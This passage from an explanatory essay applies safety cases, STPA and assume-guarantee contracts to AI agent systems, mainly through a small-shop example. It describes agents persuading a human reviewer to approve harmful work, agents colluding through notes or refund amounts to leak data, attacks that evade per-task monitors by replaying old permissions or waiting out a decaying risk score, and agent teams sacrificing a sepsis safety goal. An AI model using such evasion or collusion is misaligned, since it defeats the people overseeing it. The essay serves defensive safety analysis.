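Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, reject part of the critique because it assumes that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. The early researchers at York and Adelard called for the case to develop along with the system. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which applies Kelly's notation GSN to the problem of change, also calls for a "living argument" that always describes the system correctly. These are recommendations, and the engineers who maintained the Nimrod mostly didn't know that it had a safety case, so the critique still applies to some of what happens in practice.

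Habli and colleagues find the charge of confirmation bias more credible. Bloomfield and Rushby also take it seriously and recommend their search for defeaters to guard against it.

Hawkins tries to make challenging a safety case part of writing it. The writer breaks each claim into sub-claims using Kelly's method, but must look for reasons each level might be wrong before starting the next. Reviewers from outside the team then examine the result. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first level covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The writer treats all of these as proposals to test. Hawkins also keeps the argument about risk separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as staff qualifications, because mixing them can make a reader lose track of the hazards.

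This should help, though an author who wants the pump approved may not look hard for objections. The pump example only illustrates the method, so it can't establish whether the method makes people find more faults.

Not everyone agrees that safety cases make bias worse. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, one practitioner reports seeing no difference between assessments under safety-case rules and civil aviation assessments. Some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both. This is one person's experience, but comparing the two systems would be useful, because any approval process gives the applicant a reason to favour evidence of safety.

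Few researchers have made such comparisons. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main review relies on earlier literature and on interviews in which people assess their own practices, and reports of successful projects are detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety work has the same problem, since accidents are rare and nobody builds the same aircraft twice to compare methods. They would ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and when.

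The evidence for STPA is more specific. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. But Thomas helped develop STPA and co-wrote the account of the Google pilot. Finding more causes shows that the search was thorough, but not how many accidents it prevented, which nobody has settled for safety cases either.

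### Putting STPA results into a safety case

Engineers can use STPA to find ways a system could cause harm, and a safety case to argue that they have dealt with those dangers. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, show how to turn STPA results into a GSN diagram, using a train door controller as an example.

Their top goal is that the controller is free from unacceptable risks leading to the accidents they have identified. One branch runs as follows:

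1. The hazard is that a door closes on a person in the doorway.
2. One unsafe control action that could cause it is that the controller doesn't command the door to open when someone is in the way.
3. One reason this might happen is that the controller's process model doesn't include the rule that it must open the door in this situation.
4. The requirement that follows is that if a person is in the doorway and the door is partly open, the controller must command it to open.
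5. The evidence would be a check that engineers have implemented this requirement correctly.

The safety case's argument now includes the interactions between parts, which were missing from the shop owner's first version. A reader can also trace any requirement back to the accident it is meant to prevent. If the shop replaces its payment company, the owner can find the claims that depend on the old one.

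The safety case still assumes that the analysts' list is complete. In their diagram, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani assume that the control structure is enough to identify the unsafe control actions, and that checking the requirements deals with all the causes. They also warn that analysts commonly miss cases in the fourth step. The top goal covers only "identified accidents", which is a weaker claim than that the doors are safe.

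The size of such a safety case is another difficulty. This simple controller had three hazards and 13 unsafe control actions, which led to dozens of scenarios and dozens of diagrams. Haddon-Cave's warning about the false comfort of complexity also applies to a safety case this large.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. In the sketch, staff and automated checks oversee the agent. Mylius identified six possible losses and 18 hazards, and pursued one hazard and one loss, that of intellectual property. Mylius then worked out a loss scenario for each of four unsafe control actions.

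Only some of the causes were technical. In one scenario, staff detect a leak but delay shutting down the agent because they are under pressure to finish important work, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, a safeguard fails unnoticed because nothing reports whether it worked. A human reviewer might also approve harmful work after the agent persuades them that it is fine. This requires both a persuadable reviewer and a channel through which the agent can persuade them, so testing the reviewer and the agent separately might miss it.

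Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and that adding these causes to the sketch would strengthen it. But the sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test. Mylius did not run another method on the same system, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The four unsafe actions were chosen to illustrate the technique, so they don't show how common or serious such problems are. Mylius recommends that AI companies try STPA on a real system and record the resources it takes.

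In an earlier study, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three real systems: a statistical model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and software that turns text into images for storyboards. They spoke to people who built or used the systems, including in monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin project, and in eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image software. They identified 14 losses and drew nine control diagrams, three for each system.

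They found that the four steps worked for AI but needed some changes, which they turned into guidelines called PHASE. One change concerns who is in control. The sepsis alarm is supposed to advise the doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alarm in effect controls the doctor, and the diagram has to change even though the software is the same. They also found a kind of loss scenario that they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do faster than people change its safeguards.

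The sepsis case also supports Leveson's main point. The model could do well on an accuracy test, but a doctor who trusts it too much or misunderstands an alarm could still give the wrong diagnosis. An analyst has to study the doctor and the model together to find that risk.

None of the three systems was an agent. Rismani and colleagues expect their method to be useful for agents because it shows where people lack control. They warn that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out things like joint decisions and social influence. They add that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and suggest having several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

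### Whether STPA escapes decomposition

STPA divides a system into control loops and then into single commands, although Leveson and Thomas present it as an alternative to taking systems apart. Mylius counts this division as an advantage because it breaks a large search into small ones. STPA differs from older methods in where it divides the system. It analyzes the links between components, which a method that examines components one by one can miss.

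This deals with much of the composition problem, but the analyst can still miss combinations. In the earlier example, an agent may cut prices and may also refund the difference to recent buyers. Neither command is unsafe on its own. With STPA, the analyst can record that a price cut is unsafe when hundreds of people have just bought the item, but only if they think of that condition.

STPA also needs a control structure the analyst can identify. Leveson and Thomas write that systems theory suits designed systems "where the basic design is known and changes are controlled". They leave weather and human communities to a different body of theory. An agent deployment starts as a designed system, but some agents can change the design while they work by starting other agents or opening new channels.

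Suppose the shop's agent falls behind with email before Christmas and starts four copies of itself to help. A customer has written twice about a broken lamp, and two copies each pick up one of the emails. Both check the order database, find no refund and request one. The owner's diagram shows a single agent and no link between copies, so the analysis didn't cover two copies acting at once.

The diagram also grows quickly. If each of n agents can use three tools and give orders to every other agent, the number of control links to analyse is:

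$$3n + n(n-1)$$

One agent has 3 links, five agents have 35 and twenty have 440. With four kinds of unsafe action for each link, the owner would have 1,760 entries to consider for twenty agents, and that number could change within hours.

Leveson and Thomas handle large systems by grouping components and adding detail later. For example, they might draw two or three pilots as one "flight crew". The owner could likewise draw all the copies as one box labelled "agents". This is reasonable for studying how the group can affect the rest of the shop. But it hides whatever happens inside the group, including the case of the two copies and the broken lamp, so it brings back the composition assumption at a lower level. Experiments are needed to find out whether groups of agents are as safe as their members.

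It is better to assume nothing about what is inside the box. Using a control diagram doesn't require assuming that anyone obeys instructions, so the owner can suppose that the agents might send any request their access allows, and then check the links that leave the box. If the payment company refuses a second refund on the same order, the refusal works whether one agent asked twice or two agents asked once each. The daily cap also applies to all the agents together, provided they use the same account.

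This works for refunds because an outside company handles every request and the agents can't change its rules. The order database has no similar protection, so any copy of the agent that can run scripts can damage it, and two scripts that are harmless separately may corrupt the records if run at the same time. The owner could let only one script run at a time, on a copy of the database, and could forbid the agent from starting helpers or making new connections. The diagram would then stay accurate for longer, but the Christmas mail would take longer to answer. If the owner allows helpers, someone has to repeat the analysis as the structure changes. Resilience engineering, another branch of safety research, is largely about systems that keep changing in this way.

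## Whether safe steps and safe agents make a safe whole

An engineer has to know what each part of a system relies on before using tests of the parts to support a claim about the whole. An assume-guarantee contract records this as an assumption, which is a condition on the part's surroundings. The contract also includes a guarantee of what the part will do, which applies only while the assumption holds.

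In the duplicate refunds described earlier, the shop's agent and the payment company had these contracts, though nobody had written them down:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The payment company confirms each refund within one minute | It requests each refund once, with a valid order number |
| Payment company | Each request has a valid order number | It confirms each refund within five minutes |

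An engineer can join two components if each one's guarantee implies what the other assumes. The agent's guarantee about order numbers meets the payment company's assumption. The join fails in the other direction, because the payment company guarantees "within five minutes" and the agent assumes "within one minute". An engineer can find this fault by comparing the two rows, without having to imagine a slow week at the payment company, but only if someone has written down the one-minute assumption. Mars Polar Lander's engineers would have needed to write down that the leg sensors give no signal until touchdown.

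### Contracts that hold most of the time

No one can guarantee that a language model will do something every time, so its contracts need probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of three contracts, one per layer, in which each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees. Its example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water. The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules before the robot moves. The operational layer checks that the robot is approved for the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves.

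For illustration, they suppose that the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If nobody knows how the failures overlap, the worst case is that they never coincide, so the failure rates simply add up:

$$P(\text{all three hold}) \;\ge\; 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$$

An engineer who has measured how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked can do better. With illustrative values of 0.94 and 0.96 for the second and third layers, the result is exact:

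$$P(\text{all three hold}) = 0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

Neither formula assumes that the layers fail independently, but the second is sensitive to its inputs. If the true value for the operational layer is 0.90 rather than 0.94, the result drops to 0.821.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can replace the three layers, because the information arrives at different times. The robot can't know before setting off whether a resident will step into the corridor. This is a good argument for checking again during a task, but a weaker one for having exactly three layers in a shop, where nothing moves and the payment company's limits would have to serve as the functional layer.

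The paper sketches a design but does not test it, and Bensalem and colleagues list four limitations. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. Changing the model requires measuring the probabilities again. Several layers may rely on the same model and therefore fail together. The chain covers only a single agent and has no layer to check messages from other agents.

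Some proposals use simpler rules for combining results. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* attaches a machine-readable safety claim to each component and computes the claims for the whole automatically. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, Zhao's example of a conservative rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. That rule would not be conservative for a system that needs both components to work. If the two fail on different inputs, their failure rates of 20% and 40% add up, as above, and both work only 40% of the time. Zhao allows other rules for other arrangements, but choosing the right one requires knowing how the components interact.

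### When each agent is the other's surroundings

The robot's guarantees depend on one another in only one direction, but agents that work together often depend on each other. Suppose the shop splits its agent into a mail agent and a stock agent that leave notes for one another, and tests show that each writes no harmful notes as long as the other's notes are harmless.

Both contracts hold even if both agents write harmful notes, because then neither assumption is met and neither contract requires anything. Using the contracts to conclude that all the notes will be harmless is therefore circular. GSN does not allow loops in the diagram, but this loop is easy to miss because it runs through two assumptions attached to separate branches.

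Engineers can avoid this circularity by making each contract depend on the order of the notes. Each agent guarantees that its *next* note will be harmless if every note *so far* has been. Once the owner checks that the first notes are harmless, every later note must be harmless too. But if each note has some small chance of breaking the contract, the chance that a harmful note has appeared grows with the number of notes, and after the first harmful note, none of the guarantees apply.

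The mail agent also deals with customers, who have made no guarantees about what they send. Its own guarantee therefore has to hold for any email, which is much harder to test.

Two formal results limit what anyone can infer from approving agents one by one. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability may reach it together, when that capability requires several things at once. In the shop, one agent might be able to read customers' addresses but send nothing out, while another can send email but can't see the addresses. If they can exchange notes, they can leak the addresses. The paper's deliberately minimal counterexample rules out a general guarantee for combinations of safe agents, but does not show whether a particular combination is dangerous. The paper adds that better components cannot fix the problem. That is true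 of this pair, but preventing the agents from exchanging notes would fix it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering agents that are safe with some partners but not with others. Suppose A is safe with D, and C is safe with B, but A is dangerous with B. A list of approved agents that allows both safe pairs has to contain all four, so it also allows A to work with B. The owner can prevent this by removing A from the list, but then loses the safe pair of A and D. According to the paper, a monitor that could read every agent's context would make the problem easier, but in practice the agents may belong to different companies.

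### Small risks over many steps

Time causes trouble for a single agent too. If each of T steps has a chance of at most p of causing a disaster, then:

$$P(\text{any disaster in } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; T \times p$$

This holds no matter how the failures are related. For the shop owner, T is 240,000 actions a year and the limit is 1 in 1,000, so each action may have at most a 1 in 240 million chance of causing a £50,000 loss by itself. This is why the earlier calculation gave a requirement of 720 million clean test actions.

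The owner can relax the requirement by reducing the number of dangerous steps. If the agent's scripts are the only steps that can cause a loss that large at once, and it runs 2,000 of them a year, the limit becomes 1 in 2 million per script. That is 120 times looser, but still far too strict for the shop to verify by testing.

The bound can be pessimistic when failures are correlated. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that a fixed filter blocks the same attack every time, so its failures are not independent. In one experiment, attacks against an ordinary defence succeeded in 2.9% of five-task runs and 6.2% of both ten-task and twenty-task runs. If failures had been independent at the five-task rate, attacks would have succeeded in about 11% of twenty-task runs. All the successes in the twenty-task runs came at the third or eighth task, so the success rate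 might not level off in the same way for other attacks.

### Harm that belongs to no single step

Suppose the agent pays 300 wrongful refunds of £190 each, costing the shop £57,000. Every refund is below the £200 limit, so if "safe step" means "refund below £200", no step fails and p is zero. The bound above then gives a risk of zero despite the loss, with no error in the arithmetic.

A running total, such as the one behind the £1,000 daily cap, catches this. It works only if the harm adds up in a unit the owner can count, every instance passes a point where it is counted, and the total covers all the agents together.

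Some harms have no such total:

| Harm | A total the owner could keep | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | Pounds refunded per day, over all agents | Vouchers, free replacements |
| Copying customer records | Records opened per day | What the agent does with each record |
| Revealing a customer's details piece by piece | None that is reliable | One person asking from several accounts |
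| Replies that slowly put customers off | None | Customers who leave without complaining |

In the third row, a stranger might ask in one email which street an order is going to, in another what is in the parcel, and in a third when it will arrive. Each answer sounds like ordinary customer service, but together they would help a thief. The owner could count the facts given out about each customer, but would first have to decide which facts belong together, which is the listing problem again.

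Many safeguards start afresh with each task, so they can't keep a running total. Wu and colleagues study how an attacker can exploit this. In one attack, the attacker resubmits a refused request along with a permission issued before the refusal. A safeguard that checks only the current task finds a genuine permission and lets the request through. Wu and colleagues prove that if a monitor's evidence is identical for an attack and for honest work, the monitor must flag both equally often, however sophisticated it is. To distinguish them, it needs other evidence, such as a record of the refusal.

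Their remedy, LoopHarness, is a set of controls that keep records from one task to the next. They tested it in simulated environments on 200 tasks, with five kinds of attack that left no suspicious text. The attacks succeeded in 97.6% of 1,000 runs against a defence that reset after each task, and in 0.1% against LoopHarness. The share of legitimate target tasks the agent completed fell slightly, from 97.3% to 96.9%.

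A separate test concerned how long to remember a warning. An observation raised a risk score to 0.8, and the system blocked sensitive actions while the score was 0.5 or more. In one version the score shrank by a factor of 0.7 with each quiet task, so an attacker had only to wait:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56 \;\text{(blocked)}, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.7^2 = 0.392 \;\text{(allowed)}$$

When the score could fall, no attack succeeded after one quiet task, but 97.0% succeeded after two. None succeeded after one, two or four quiet tasks when the score never fell. However, a score that never falls lets anyone who can trigger the warning stop the work permanently. When the attacker's only aim was to trigger the warning, no run finished all its tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system needs a secure way to clear a warning, which they have not built.

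Wu and colleagues also bound the number of forbidden irreversible actions, however long the agent runs. The system counts those that break its rules and halts when the count reaches a budget B. If one task can include at most m irreversible actions, the total is at most B + m − 1. For forbidden actions that comply with the rules, they assume that a checker has at least a probability δ of detecting each task that contains one, which limits the average number to m/δ. With B = 3, m = 5 and δ = 1/2, there would be at most 7 forbidden actions that break the rules and an average of at most 10 that comply with them.

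The bound counts actions, not damage, so it treats seventeen wrongful refunds of £200, which would cost the shop £3,400, the same as seventeen bad scripts, which could destroy its database. Nobody knows δ for the shop, either. The attack results are also less impressive than they look, because each kind of attack targeted one of LoopHarness's components. Removing the matching component brought that attack's success rate back above 95%. This shows that the components work against the attacks they were matched with, but it is little evidence about attacks that nobody had in mind. All the runs used a single assignment of models and one random seed.

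### Teams of agents

The composition assumption can also fail when nobody is attacking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, one as manager and eight as programmers. In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a safety goal of catching 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. On the test data, catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

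The teams mostly sacrificed safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two less capable models. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a single agent's test, or from the same team's results on another job.

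Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents with one module each were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This figure needs some caution because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for each label. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap with only one of the five models.

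Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in nearly every case.

The agents in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) looked at agents that serve different people and draw on the same limited resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. In each, they compared one agent acting for everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent.

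The single agent did better than the team in every setting. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, and the team achieved 30%. The reasons varied. On the budget, many agents in large teams never acted. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent a user's special request to the agent placing the order, but about half the time that agent placed the order before the message arrived. Each agent could handle its own user's request, but the group failed because the agents mistimed their actions.

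Similar agents can also do harm by making the same reasonable choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When given a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any one agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents built on two other model families shifted the same way but did not all crowd onto one road.

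These experiments are strong evidence that a safety case for one agent doesn't carry over to a group. They don't show how often groups go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks with conflicting goals or scarce resources. *Worse Together* also mostly measures how well the group served its users, which is not the same as safety.

A team is not necessarily worse than a single agent. In the clinic, three extra instructions, such as booking the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent succeeded 84.3% of the time. The researchers worked out these instructions by studying the team's failures, which a developer can see only by testing the team.

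### Building a system that comes apart

The owner can also weaken the links between parts, as the thick wall did in the four-room building. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, identifies five places in an agent system where such walls could go: between the agent and its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and the outside content it reads. At each, it proposes a contract stating what may cross and with what authority. Many failures that look different, such as a poisoned web page and a misused tool, begin when something crosses a boundary with more authority than it should have.

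Four changes would make the shop easier to take apart, and each has a price:

| Change | What it prevents | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| *Isolation:* separate agents read the mail and run the scripts | An email reaching the database directly | The script agent can't read the email to see what the customer meant |
| *Narrow permissions:* the mail agent can refund only the sender's own orders | Refunds on other people's orders | A customer who writes from a new address has to wait for a person |
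| *Reversible actions:* refunds wait a day, and scripts run on a copy of the database | Damage before anyone can notice | Speed, and the work of merging in orders that arrive meanwhile |
| *Typed interface:* the agents exchange forms and no free text | Hidden instructions passing from one agent to the other | Requests that fit no form |

A typed interface accepts only values of fixed kinds. The shop's form might contain an order number, one of six reasons, and a whole number of pounds up to 200. With 50,000 orders, there are 60 million possible forms, but ordinary code can check each form it receives against the order record before passing it on. This also breaks the circle described earlier, because the script agent's contract now assumes only that it receives a valid form, and a simple program guarantees that however the mail agent behaves.

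A valid form can still contain false information, such as a customer's lie about a broken lamp, and 300 refunds of £190 can each have a valid form. The owner therefore still needs the daily cap. Two agents could also communicate secretly through the amounts they choose. Jing and colleagues warn that a robust defence at one boundary doesn't make the system safe, because a failure can start at one boundary and cause damage at another. They found much less systematic work on isolating agents from each other, and on recovering after an attack has reached shared memory, than on attacks through user messages.

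Isolating agents can make them much less useful. If a tenth of the shop's 50,000 yearly emails fit no form, a person has to answer 5,000 emails a year, which takes more than 400 hours at five minutes each. Paliskara and colleagues tested a more drastic kind of isolation by stopping the agents from messaging each other. On the computing budget, the Opus 5 team's result fell from 30% to 7% of the best possible.

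In the clinic, however, the same team did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). The clinic's agents still shared a calendar and patient notes, which the agents working on the budget did not have. This suggests a good shared record can replace much of the conversation between agents, at least for work as structured as booking appointments. A shared record is also easier to inspect than thousands of private messages, so the owner should try one first.

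Isolation also conflicts with the remedy that worked best for Srinivasan's teams, a safety lead who could see the whole program and change any file. The owner could compromise by letting a checking agent read everything but act only to stop the others. That role has not had an equivalent test. In the experiment, the closest equivalent was reviewers who could only send work back, and they did not reliably close the gap.

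## Safeguards that fail together

A checking agent is useful only if it notices mistakes that the other agents miss. Suppose the payment company won't enforce a refund cap, and the shop owner relies on three other safeguards. A content filter reads incoming mail, a spending check compares refunds with the order record, and an employee reviews refunds before they are paid. About once a year, something sets off a run of wrongful refunds that would cost more than £16,000 if not stopped. In separate tests, each safeguard missed 1 in 100 such runs. The owner's safety case allows a 3 in 10,000 chance of losing that much on refunds in a year. Whether the safeguards meet this limit depends on how often all three miss the same run, which the separate tests did not measure.

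### Needing every claim, or only one safeguard

An argument that needs all its sub-claims to be true is not very sensitive to how they are related. Take ten sub-claims, each held with 99% confidence. The ten doubts of 1% add up to at most 10%, so:

$$P(\text{all ten hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.90$$

If ten sub-claims each had a 99% chance of being true and were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. Assuming the worst possible dependence between them lowers this by less than half a percentage point, to 90%.

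Safeguards are different, because the shop loses money only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the chance is 0.01³, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three at once. That cause accounts for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures, about 0.009 for each safeguard, coincide only by chance:

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \;\approx\; 0.001 + 0.009^3 \;\approx\; 0.001$$

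In the worst case, every run that gets past one safeguard also gets past the other two, so all three fail together in 1 in 100 runs. The rate can't be higher, because all three can't fail together more often than any one of them fails.

| How the failures overlap | Chance that all three miss a run | Compared with the limit of 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 times lower |
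| A tenth share one cause | 1 in 1,000 | More than 3 times too high |
| They always coincide | 1 in 100 | 33 times too high |

All three rows are consistent with the same test results. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would improve the figure in the first row to 1 in 100 million, but would barely change the figure in the second row if the shared cause disabled it too.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. In the shop, the cause could be a wrong order record that two checks both read. The agent can edit these records. If it marks delivered parcels as lost, it misleads both the spending check and the reviewer, and nothing in the customers' polite emails would trigger the filter.

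### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program. The versions run side by side and the majority answer wins. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs really fail independently. (This is the same Leveson who later developed STAMP.)

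Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases, which they estimated equaled about twenty years of use.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the roughly 127 we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

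Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer considered an angle of zero degrees but forgot 180. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made some of the same mistakes as others.

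The experiment covered one small problem, and most of its programmers had little professional experience. It counted a program as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could be counted as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed, which a comparison might have caught. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

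Later writers mostly accepted the main point. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish independence at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, called claims of independence between versions "not believable".

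### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programmers who never meet can write programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives:

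$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs nearly always vary in difficulty, so separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts.

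The effect can be large. Suppose 2% of the shop's wrongful runs start with emails that are hard to judge. Each safeguard misses half of these, as if by a separate coin toss, and catches everything else. Each safeguard then misses 1 run in 100, as before, but the chance that all three miss a run is:

$$0.02 \times 0.5^3 = 0.0025, \text{ or 1 in 400}$$

This can happen without a wrong database entry or any other breakdown. It gets much worse if a cheat learns which emails are hard and sends only those, since they will get past all three safeguards one time in eight.

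### Language models that check other models

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), programmers have begun experimenting again with multiple versions of the same program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Developers also use language models to check agents, but this works badly if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent.

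*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

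This affects models that act as judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

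A panel of judges may therefore contain much less evidence than its size suggests. A standard formula converts n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

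Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But how much people disagreed on each item explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Some items were hard for the models but not for people, which is a reason to include a person among the safeguards. However, a test that treats the human majority as correct can't reveal mistakes that most people share.

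The problem seems to persist in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

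The owner can estimate what such a correlation would mean for the shop. If two filters miss a fraction p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two filters each miss 1 in 100 attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss about 1 in 177 attacks. If the misses were independent, both would miss 1 in 10,000. The second filter therefore catches a little under half of the attacks the first one misses, though the owner might have expected it to catch 99%. The correlation for attacks on a shop could be higher or lower than the one in Hossain's test.

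### Whether a different model helps

Choosing a checker from another company may help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 models from five families and read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, in the formula, much of the overlap comes from the individual error rates, and a different model may also be less accurate.

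Pairing models that differ more in capability may help more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. With their approximate error rates, the formula implies that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But in about 30% of all cases, the small model would dispute a correct answer from the leading model. The shop would need someone to settle those disputes, and that person would soon tire of false alarms.

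A different type of judge can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" sold as cheaper, faster judges. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper cautions that two products are too few to represent the class, and that ambiguous marking rules may have caused some of the overlap.

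These experiments give reason not to start by assuming that two checks fail independently when both rely on language models. They used questions, claims and written answers, so they don't measure how often a shop's safeguards would miss the same fraud.

### Confidence in the argument as a whole

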